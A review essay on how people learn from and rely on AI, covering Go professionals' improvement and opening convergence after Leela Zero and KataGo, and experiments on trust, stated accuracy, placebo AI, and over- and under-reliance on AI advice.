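The two studies of move quality use the same basic method. They run an engine on the position and compare the chance of winning after the move it rates highest with the chance after the move the human played. If the chance is 55 percent after the engine's move and 52 percent after the human's, the human has lost 3 percentage points. Shin and colleagues use KataGo, and Choi and colleagues use Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the published design of AlphaGo's successor.

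By this measure, professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved quickly. Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than the best humans. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points of win rate with each opening move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, or about 30 percent. They also made a third fewer serious errors, and their worst opening mistake was about a fifth smaller.

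The gain is modest when measured in territory. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale reports that one point of compensation on an empty board moves White's win rate from 44 to 60 percent. An improvement of 0.756 percentage points per move adds up to about 11 percentage points over a player's first 15 moves, or roughly 0.7 of a point on the board at that rate.

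This measure is circular because the moves are scored by the same kind of engine that the players had been studying. A player who copies KataGo's top choice gets a perfect score from KataGo whether or not the move is good, even in a ring position where KataGo is about to lose a huge group. Few openings are like that, and these engines beat every professional on even terms, so playing more like them is probably an improvement. The scores can't confirm this, because using an engine to score the moves already assumes it.

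Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluation, but they can only show that some players improved more than others. Every game has one winner, so professionals as a group win half their games however much they all improve. Choi and colleagues found that players under about 27 gained 0.2 to 0.27 points of win rate per move more than older players. The younger players' share of wins against older ones also rose, from 53.1 to 58.5 percent. After adjusting for rankings and other differences, the researchers estimated the gain in the chance of winning at 2.4 percentage points and attributed about a fifth of it to better opening moves. Some of the rest may be unrelated to engines, since a 17-year-old in 2016 would normally be a better player by 2019.

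### The year and a half after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but for the next year and a half professionals played hardly any better. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) scored 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played before the match, between the match and the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, and after the release. The average loss per move fell very slightly in the second period and markedly in the third.

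The obvious difference is that players could set up any position in Leela Zero and see how it rated the possible moves, whereas AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had chosen.

Choi and colleagues put the turning point eight months earlier, but the two sets of results fit together fairly well, with a small gain from Leela and a larger one after Leela Zero. They estimate a gain of only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after Leela's release, growing by about 0.12 every quarter after that. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), tracks the younger players' advantage over the older ones, which averaged about 0.12 in the last three quarters of 2017 and 0.29 in 2018.

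Awe of the engines does not seem to have been enough to improve play, because top professionals had changed their minds about the machines, and by their own account their style too, before their moves got much better. On 31 December 2016 Ke Jie wrote on Weibo that the programs had shown that "humans are all wrong". In comments that DeepMind (2017) published the following April, Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said that AlphaGo made players feel more free and that everyone was now trying new styles.

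Weak programs that players could consult freely did not help either. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, whose rating was just under 2,000 when the best humans were rated around 3,800.

The delay could still come from a slow reaction to AlphaGo's victory, because professionals might have needed a year or more to learn from its games. Shin, Kim and Kim have some evidence against this. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and the players in their sample had no access to engines while serving. Players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, but the conscripts did not, even though they must have known about AlphaGo as well as anyone. However, soldiers presumably also get less practice of other kinds, so the comparison probably exaggerates the engines' effect.

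It is less clear how having the engines helped players. Shin, Kim and Kim credit the chance to see the program's reasoning. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this, because the amateurs he has seen discussing engines online mostly look for moves where their win rate drops. He suspects that players learned by absorbing an enormous number of examples. A strong amateur replied under his essay that players learn by testing their own ideas against the program. For example, a player might think the opponent has a good answer to the program's suggested move, but find that answer missing from the program's predicted line. He then plays it out on the board and discovers that it fails because of one particular stone. This requires a program that players can test moves on, and it also gives them many examples.

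Leela Zero made both kinds of study possible on the same day, so we can't use the timing to separate them. There is good evidence that access mattered much more than awe, but considerably weaker evidence that players came to understand the reasons for the engine's moves.

### Everyone's favourite corner

Players' openings became more alike, as we would expect if they were mostly copying the engines. Go players begin in the corners, where they follow joseki, sequences of moves that generations of players have judged fair to both sides. *The dual edges of AI* defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting starts. For about 15 years before Leela, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of play. The top four's combined share then jumped to as much as 37 percent. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, but it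 soon accounted for 18.7 percent of play.

The study also uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from choosing among about 200 equally common patterns (1 divided by 0.005) to about 20.

This seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that play became more original, but both can be true because their measure covers the whole board. They count a move as novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the archive contains, and after 2016 such moves began to come earlier in the game. Players who know ten patterns for each of the four corners can combine them in 10,000 ways, even without varying the order of play. So when many players adopt the same few new patterns, nearly every game can still produce a new whole-board sequence, even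 if each corner looks familiar.

On average, novel moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones after the engines arrived, but the gap had shrunk from about 0.61 points to about 0.09. Professionals could now try something new with almost no loss in move quality.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 percent of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent among the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* takes this as a sign of understanding, since an engine doesn't explain its moves and only a very good player can work out how to follow them up. That is plausible, but top players also have the most to gain from memorising. Choi and colleagues found that move quality improved by up to 44.8 percent among top players and up to 49.3 percent among those at the bottom of the rankings. If top players converged more because they understood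 the moves better, one might expect their move quality to have improved more too.

### What a concordance rate can show

According to published figures, Shin Jinseo plays the engine's first choice on 37.5 percent of his moves (his concordance rate), compared with an average of 28.5 percent among professionals. He plays a different move the other 62.5 percent of the time.

The match rate depends heavily on which moves it includes. In Shin and colleagues' data, about 40 percent of professional moves since 1950 match KataGo's first choice. That is higher than Shin Jinseo's rate, even though most of those players had never seen an engine, because the data cover only the first 60 moves of each game, when the engine's choice is often easier to guess.

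A high rate of matching the engine's moves also has two possible causes, since a player may copy the moves or find them himself. For example, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses one measure of adaptation to AI both to show that professionals learned from engines and to detect a professional who cheated with one.

A program can also get stronger without agreeing more often with professionals. Facebook AI (2019) reported that its program ELF OpenGo stopped improving at predicting professionals' moves after less than a tenth of its training, but kept getting stronger.

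Positions with several equally good moves offer a better way to tell copying from skill. Someone who judges moves for himself has no reason to prefer the engine's first choice to its equally good second. Someone who memorises will play the first. Choi and colleagues come close to this test by comparing how much more often younger players than older ones began to match the engine:

| The move is among the engine's | Extra increase for younger players |
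|---|---|
| First choice | 3.1 points |
| Top three | 2.5 points |
| Top five | 1.8 points |

Of the younger players' 3.1-point shift, 1.3 points came from moves that the engine already ranked second to fifth, so about two-fifths of the shift consisted of swapping one of the engine's recommendations for another. If the players had only been replacing bad moves with the engine's favourite, all three figures would be the same. Some of the swaps were surely improvements, but tuesdaybornwhale says that early in a game more than ten moves are often about equally good. The table is therefore some of the best evidence of copying in any of the studies.

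Players describe their training in similar terms. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jinseo said he had used an engine since 2017 and that the new way to learn was to understand the win rate it gives each move. Professionals used to replay their games together and argue about which moves were mistakes, but he said this became "almost meaningless" once they had engines.

MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in February 2026 with *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. According to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, the feature describes professionals who try to reproduce engine moves as closely as possible and whose openings have lost much of their individual style. That summary is not entirely reliable, since it wrongly calls Ke Jie South Korean, but the count of corner patterns supports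 its account. The same player may also memorise some moves and work out the reasons for others, as Shin Jinseo did in his 2026 match.

### Are the gains only memorised openings?

tuesdaybornwhale argues that professionals have hardly improved at all in the part of the game that matters. By this account, a tournament player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 and plays the rest of the opening from memory, so better scores there mean only that people have memorised the engine's favourite patterns.

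Shin and colleagues anticipated this and tested it in five ways. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games no longer matched any in the archive, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. Novelty still rose when they excluded novel moves that matched KataGo's choice, and when they added 600,000 engine moves to the archive as if those had been played first.

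Most of these tests don't rule out the objection. Go players memorise corners, and a corner can be familiar even when the whole board is new. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the position was new from move 7, yet both players had memorised every move they made through move 36. A memorised second choice counts as differing from KataGo, and an opponent who switches to an equally good move is still playing something familiar. The 600,000 engine moves don't settle the question either, because they make up about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and ten patterns in each of the four corners already allow 10,000 combinations.

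The claim that the gains stop at move 60 has less support. Shin and colleagues say in a footnote that learning seems concentrated in the first 60 moves, citing Shin, Kim and Kim's 2021 study of Korean professionals. But that study counts each player's moves separately, and it found gains in each player's first 50 moves, which is up to about move 100 of the game. If memorising is hopeless after move 60, as the objection says, then the gains over the next 40 moves must have come from something else.

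Choi and colleagues' 2021 version reports the younger players' extra gain as an average over moves 1–30, 1–60 and so on. As another check, we can use these averages to estimate the extra gain in each block of 30 moves. The average is 0.209 over moves 1–30 and 0.183 over moves 1–60, for example, so the figure for moves 31–60 is roughly 2 × 0.183 − 0.209, or 0.16.

| Moves | Average from move 1 | Implied for this block |
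|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.21 |
| 31–60 | 0.183 | 0.16 |
| 61–90 | 0.169 | 0.14 |
| 91–120 | 0.156 | 0.12 |

The advantage is smaller at move 60 but still present. Beyond move 120, an increasing number of games have ended, so the sample changes. Over moves 1–180, the average advantage falls to 0.053, too small to distinguish from zero. The table compares young players with old ones, so part of the advantage could come from teenagers growing stronger with age.

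The objection is well supported from about move 100 onwards, where Shin, Kim and Kim found that their curves for the periods before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero overlap. Their method may hide some progress, because a one-point mistake lowers the win rate a lot in a close game and very little in a lopsided one. According to *The dual edges of AI*, the new corner patterns are more even than the old ones. If games now stay close for longer, the same middle-game mistake lowers the win rate more than it used to. This could hide a modest improvement in play, but hardly one as large as in the opening.

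Choi and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. A professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar opening moves 100 times, but each later position only once. This repetition would help him more in the opening whether he was memorising moves or learning principles. But principles should carry over to new positions, and there is little sign that they did after move 100.

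### What the archive leaves out

A game record contains a player's moves but not the reasons for them, so it can't show directly whether the player was deferring to an engine. Suppose two players open with the new favourite pattern. One has tried every answer he could think of against the engine and seen why each fails, while the other has memorised its eight moves. Their records are identical until an opponent plays a move neither has studied.

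Copying an opening is not necessarily bad judgment, either. *The dual edges of AI* finds that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later play, where preparation can't help. Openings are also where the engines are most reliable. A player who defers to the engine in the opening and saves his thinking for a complicated fight follows much the same rule Lange recommends, as long as he can handle the positions that result.

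The studies of move quality can roughly detect under-reliance on engines, but not over-reliance. A player who could have studied with Leela Zero but keeps losing win rate in a common opening is probably not using good advice. But if a professional follows his engine into a mistake, an engine of the same kind will usually score the mistake as a perfect move. The results would therefore miss any harm from copying, except where it made players lose to opponents who copied less.

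The records also don't show who used an engine, how often, or which suggestions they rejected. Choi and colleagues had no data on individual use, so they used age and nationality as proxies. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. An expert told the researchers that the Japanese regard Go as an art, which might have slowed adoption. The researchers also suggest that older professionals trust algorithms less, but they did not measure trust. Older players may instead have had less time to study or found it harder to change thirty-year-old habits.

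tuesdaybornwhale gives one example of how far a player's beliefs can stray from his moves. An old acquaintance had reached the top rank on an online server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made him so strong. His games showed that he was cheating in every one. tuesdaybornwhale thinks that such players believe they are still choosing their own moves, although they nearly always end up playing the engine's. Researchers with only the game records could have detected the cheating, but they would not have learned that he thought the skill was his.

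## Experiments that change what people believe about an AI's ability

Researchers can only guess from game records what players believe about engines. In an experiment, they can change a belief directly by giving two groups the same system, telling each group something different about it, and comparing what the groups do.

### Telling people how accurate a model is

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, subjects read about the couple, guessed whether one of them would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some subjects nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had correctly predicted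 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of an earlier set of dates. Everyone saw the same predictions.

The main question was how often subjects who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. They switched more often if they had heard that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate than if they had heard 60 percent, 70 percent or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

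After 20 dates, subjects learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent. Over the next 20 dates, the difference in switching between the groups was about half what it had been, so learning the scores weakened the effect of the stated accuracy but did not eliminate it. The stated accuracy now explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in switching, but this measure grows with the square of the difference, so it fell more sharply than the difference did.

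In a second experiment, 757 people were told the model was either 60 or 90 percent accurate and then saw it score either 55 or 100 percent. The claim still mattered after a perfect score, but had no detectable effect after a score of 55. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap between the claims to 50 and 90 percent, and the claim then mattered even after a score of 55. The observed score also mattered, whichever claim people had heard.

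The researchers had tested their models on 500 dates, though subjects heard only that the set was large. If a model gets 475 of those right and then 16 of the next 20, its overall accuracy falls only from 95 to 94.4 percent, so someone who thinks the new dates are like the old ones should barely change their mind. If they suspect the new dates are different, they should mostly go by the 80 percent accuracy on those 20. Cutting the difference in half is a reasonable compromise.

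The subjects' other reaction is harder to justify by the model's record alone. People who were told the model was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent still followed it slightly more afterwards, as did every other group. Yin and colleagues think the subjects were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model, so most had just learned that it was better at the task than they were. The exception was a model that scored 55 percent after a claim of 90 percent. Even people who had scored below 55 percent themselves did not follow it significantly more afterwards.

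Most subjects would have scored higher by always following the model, so the low claims about its ability did harm by making them follow it less. If the model had been worse, the high claims would have done harm instead. Readers can't tell from the switching figures, or from other counts of agreement, whether following the model more often helped or hurt.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues put errors into 10, 30 or 50 percent of the diagrams that an AI tool drew for 577 people (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). People relied on the tool less when they saw more errors.

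### Stated motives and imaginary help

In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told people before they talked to a chatbot either that it was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. The chatbot was the same each time, but people who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

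These ratings don't show whether people judged the same replies differently, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Someone who expects a caring listener may write more openly and get better replies. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone identical predictions.

Placebo experiments remove the AI altogether. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers falsely told some participants that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them. Participants who believed this rated their own performance more highly than those who expected no support did, but the two groups' error rates did not detectably differ.

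Two later studies disagree about whether imaginary help can improve actual performance:

| Study | What people believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* | An AI was choosing their puzzles | Higher ratings of their own performance, same error rate |
| *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) | An AI was helping, in some cases badly | Faster and better performance |
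| *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) | An AI was supporting their pointing device | Higher expectations, same ratings and performance |

The improvement in the second study is strange because it appeared even after the researchers had told people to expect the AI to perform poorly. The paper's full title quotes someone who had "no doubt" that this AI would help as others do, so some participants may not have believed the warning. They may also have tried harder because they thought they were testing a new technology. A comparison group given an equally new gadget with no mention of AI would help separate these explanations, and the 2026 study recommends such controls.

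The 2026 study used a standard test of pointing devices, in which people hit targets of different sizes and distances as fast as they can, so participants may have had little room to improve by trying harder. Its authors conclude from the wider literature that effects on measured performance are inconsistent and often absent. There is much stronger evidence that people expect more from a supposed AI than that they perform better with one. A person who says that an AI tool has made them more productive may therefore be reporting what they expected.

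### What one silly mistake seems to prove

Most people see only a few of a chatbot's answers and have to guess from them how it will do on other questions. Such guesses are fairly easy to make about people, since anyone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

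Suppose a lawyer thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is like a person, a strong one gets 98 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80 and 20 percent. If human difficulty makes no difference to it, a strong one gets 65 percent of all questions right and a weak one 25 percent. (These figures are invented.) Either way, she starts by giving it a 45 percent chance on a hard question. She then sees one answer and updates by Bayes' rule:

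| The answer she sees | Chance on the next hard question, if it is like a person | Chance if human difficulty is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 48% | 54% |
| Hard question, right | 59% | 54% |
| Hard question, wrong | 34% | 38% |
| Easy question, wrong | 25% | 38% |

For example, a strong human-like chatbot fails an easy question 2 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent. After one such failure, the chance that it is strong is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 percent, and its chance on a hard question is

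$$0.09\times 0.70+0.91\times 0.20\approx 0.25$$

If human difficulty is irrelevant, she has marked the chatbot down 13 points too far for a silly mistake and would give it 5 points too many for a brilliant answer.

To see whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 school maths questions and measured how many people got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 percent right, and it did no better on the questions that people found easy. The researchers then asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly.

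People guessed that the AI had correctly answered about 90 percent of the easiest questions and 65 percent of the hardest, when it got roughly 80 percent of both right. Their guesses averaged 80 percent, almost exactly its true accuracy, so the average alone would have made them look well calibrated.

The researchers also showed people ChatGPT's real answer to one question and asked them to re-estimate its chances of answering another correctly. By the researchers' regression figures, a correct answer raised people's estimates by about 13 percentage points more if the question was hard than if it was easy. A wrong answer lowered them by about 5 points more if the question was easy than if it was hard. In this experiment, then, the question's difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT was right than when it was wrong.

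However, a brilliant answer may have made their estimates more accurate, because the question they were reconsidering was always a very hard one, where people tended to underestimate ChatGPT. On an easy question, where they already expected too much, the same increase in their estimates would have made those estimates less accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found that people were more likely to change their minds after an error. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated a language model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and estimated again. For most pairs of questions picked at random, the estimate stayed the same. The researchers trained a program on these judgments to predict when people would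 change their estimate. It predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. This is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's result, because Vafa and colleagues predicted how often people change their minds, not how far.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user, knowing this, uses it only for arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all mathematics and gets wrong answers to single-variable problems.

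They looked for this effect in eight real models, using their program to estimate what people would believe. GPT-4 ranked first for users who would rely on a model at better than even odds, and last for users who demanded 99 percent confidence. But on the second measure all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the rest. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the beliefs were predicted by the program rather than measured in people. The result is therefore weak evidence that the problem is common, although the argument shows that it can happen.

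People also seem to project human choices onto AI, as well as human ideas of difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

How much projection misleads people today depends on the model. The best models of late 2026 make fewer silly mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023, but Kelly and colleagues found that they still misread images. A user who sees a model miscount coffee mugs could wrongly conclude that it is bad at law.

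### Projection when people must choose

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people would learn to use an AI only where it was better than humans. They sorted maths questions into a blue set, which people found easy, and a green set, which they found hard. Humans correctly answered 78 percent of the blue questions and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI correctly answered 66 percent of each. In each of 60 rounds, a participant gave one question to either a human or the AI and learned whether the answer was right. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each colour.

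The best policy was to give the AI only the green questions. Half of the 117 participants saw a named AI that typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34 percent of them ended up giving it every question. The other half saw the same AI presented as a "black box", and only 15 percent did so. In the chatbot group, 55 percent found the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black box group. The name, the typing and the wording all changed together, so we can't tell which mattered.

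Giving every question to the AI was a fairly small mistake. On the 20 final questions, the best policy would get 14.4 right on average, the AI alone 13.2 and humans alone 10.1. Never using the AI would therefore lose 4.3 correct answers, compared with 1.2 for always using it. The researchers had chosen the success rates to encourage too much trust, so the experiment can't show which mistake is more common elsewhere.

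In their field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, a person might mistakenly explain where to install one, but would not give advice on baby food.

Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of its performance by 80 percent more than understandable ones did. At the end, parents could choose a link to either Dewey or some articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39 percent chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Only 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

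If Kasparov did think Deep Blue's random 44th move was a deep one, he reacted to a strange mistake in the opposite way from the parents. They knew they were looking at mistakes, but Kasparov had to work out for himself whether the move was one.

### A study of disclosure with simulated players

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) examines how StarCraft II players respond when told that their opponent is a superhuman AI. In the game, players build and command armies in real time. The paper concludes that disclosure can reduce suspicion but also leads skilled players to decide that the AI is unbeatable and settle for lesser goals, such as delaying defeat.

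The "expert" and "novice" players behind its main results were simulated by Gemini, Google's language model. The researchers' prompts gave each character a skill level and a set of biases, specified whether the character knew about the AI's abilities, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The prompts also restated the character's biases, such as overreacting to recent losses, and the researchers threw out runs that didn't fit the character. The results show how a language model simulates players, not how people behave.

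The simulated experts' average trust rose from 1.70 to 4.35 with disclosure. Without it, every one of them gave the AI the worst possible score for toxicity, which would be surprising among real players. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the experts' rise in trust as a significant decrease in one passage. It attributes the scores without disclosure to a human-level AI in one place and a superhuman AI in another, so it isn't clear that the comparison changed only what the players knew.

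Chua and colleagues also ran a small study with 32 real people. Those who faced the superhuman AI gave these average ratings:

| Players | Trust, not told | Trust, told | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 4.80 | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Intermediate | 3.75 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Expert | 3.25 | 4.60 | 3.75 | 3.00 |

Real players at every skill level rated the AI as less fair when they knew it was superhuman, while simulated novices and experts rated it as more fair. But the 32 real players were split across three conditions and three skill levels, an average of fewer than four per group, so one or two unusual players could have produced any of these differences.

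### Who changes their mind, and for how long

People generally rely more on a system, or at least expect more from it, after hearing that it is good. This was true of the laypeople who volunteer for online studies, and Yin and colleagues found no general differences by age, sex or education. We can learn much less about professionals from these experiments. Someone like Shin Jinseo, who has played against KataGo for years, has far more results to go by than 20 speed dates. A claim about its accuracy should therefore affect him less, though he has also had more time to form his own beliefs.

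Nearly all of these effects were measured within a single sitting. In that time, a stated accuracy lost about half its influence once people saw a score. People's assumption that an AI's abilities are closely related seems to last longer. A third of the people with the chatty AI still gave it everything after 60 rounds, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people kept this assumption even after seeing evidence against it.

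This makes sense, because people need only one overall score to see that a claimed accuracy is wrong. To discover that an AI is good at hard questions and mediocre at easy ones, they have to keep a separate score for each. Dreyfuss and Raux helped their participants do this by colouring the questions, but a lawyer using a chatbot doesn't get that help.

Low expectations of an AI may last the longest, because people who act on them have little chance of finding out that they are wrong. This was true of the parents who turned Dewey down after a few strange answers, and it is also true of a doubter who overrides every odd move.

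## Experiments that measure when people follow right and wrong advice

A parent who rejects Dewey's advice after a few strange answers may be losing good advice or avoiding bad advice. To tell which, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone, what the AI advised and what the person finally answered. The standard experiment collects these in that order, as the speed-dating experiment did. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design.

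### Counting both errors

Suppose a chess student solves 200 puzzles with a program's help. (The counts are invented.)

| Her first answer | The program's advice | Puzzles | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

She gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 6 of 20 cases, so her over-reliance rate is 30 percent. She refused right advice in 12 of 40 cases, so her under-reliance rate is also 30 percent. Her accuracy rose from 60 to 71 percent, but the program alone would have scored 70 percent. If she had kept all her right answers and accepted all the right advice, she would have scored 80 percent.

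An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of the 22 studies, also counts the bottom row as over-reliance, because she ended up wrong after wrong advice. This raises her rate to 46 out of 60, or 77 percent, though the advice made her result no worse in 40 of those cases.

If someone asks the student how much she trusts the program, she might say 6 out of 10. No one could tell from that number how often she follows the program when it is right or how often she follows it when it is wrong. Perhaps she follows it too readily in tactical fights and too rarely in endgames, and the two average out to a moderate score. If so, a teacher who tells her to trust the program more will improve her endgames but worsen her play in tactical fights.

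Real people also make both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they gave up the right answer 94 times out of 203, or 46 percent. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they stayed wrong 281 times out of 481, or 58 percent. Under-reliance therefore led to about three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance, although Chen and colleagues conclude that users over-rely on AI. The participants got 68 percent of their final answers right, compared with 77 percent for the AI.

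A few of those 94 losses were probably slips, since people changed 5 percent of their right answers to wrong ones even when the AI was also right.

### Opposite errors at high and low trust

A trust score is more useful if researchers ask for it often and look at what the person does next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

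When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The laypeople showed the same pattern. Across the groups, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well one person's trust score predicts what that person will do. The researchers also did not assign trust at random, and a doctor who reports low trust may be more sure of his own diagnoses.

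Rejecting the AI's advice can be reasonable. The doctors were right 74 percent of the time on their own. The AI, which the researchers simulated, was right 71 percent of the time and made its errors at random. If the doctors' own errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the AI would be right in only about 41 percent of disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should usually have kept his own diagnosis.

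But the doctor also saw how confident the AI was in each answer, and those confidence figures were accurate. By the same reasoning, the AI would be right in about 72 percent of disagreements when it was 90 percent confident and in about 26 percent when it was 55 percent confident. A doctor who switched to the AI's answer only when its confidence was high could therefore be right more often than either would be alone. Srinivasan and Thomason then tested ways to reduce both errors, such as showing different explanations when trust was high and when it was low.

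### Two AIs on a quiz team

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested experienced quiz players in real competition. Each team had up to three people and two AIs. On the questions relevant here, the people agreed on a first answer, saw each AI's suggestion, confidence and reasons, and then decided together. They made 1,440 such decisions over 24 matches.

Their first answers were right 43 percent of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59 percent of the time. After discussion, the teams were right 82 percent of the time. They missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI, and gave up only 1.7 percent of the answers they had right at the start.

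These rates are far lower than those for the diabetes questions. One reason is that in half of all cases the players had no first answer or little confidence in it, and then they took an AI's answer 96 percent of the time. Players with no first answer had none to give up, so the low rate of missed chances is weaker evidence about players who had a definite wrong answer in mind.

When one AI backed the players' wrong answer, the players missed 64.5 percent of their chances to correct it. If the overall rate of missed chances was 3.9 percent, such cases can't have made up more than about 6 percent of all chances. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10 percent of the time.

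Gor and colleagues call the first effect confirmation bias. It may partly be good sense. Suppose the players are right 43 percent of the time and the AI 59 percent, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. Then an answer they share is right with a probability of

$$\frac{0.43\times 0.59}{0.43\times 0.59+0.57\times 0.41\times 0.1}\approx 0.92$$

The 64.5 percent counts only cases where the shared answer was wrong, so it can't show that trusting a match is a bad policy. A match is much weaker evidence when a question leads everyone to the same mistake. If players and AI share their wrong answer half the time when both are wrong, the probability that a matching answer is right drops to 68 percent. Gor and colleagues used questions written to be hard for both people and AI, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Two AIs can also share mistakes because they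 run on the same language model, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

The AIs' stated confidence was of little use to players, who were right 52 percent of the time when they chose an answer because of it. But they learned from experience. When the two AIs disagreed, players picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later.

On other questions, an AI could answer by itself unless its team had muted it beforehand. One AI interrupted a question about a man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. Most mutings came too late, after the AI had lost points. But 18 percent came too early, by an average of about ten questions, so teams sometimes played half a game without an AI that would have helped them.

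### Radiologists who followed too much and too little

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in this table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release:

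| Radiologists | Number | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have misread alone. The ten right suggestions at the start also led them to overestimate the system. This was reasonable, because a program that errs 30 percent of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3 percent of the time.

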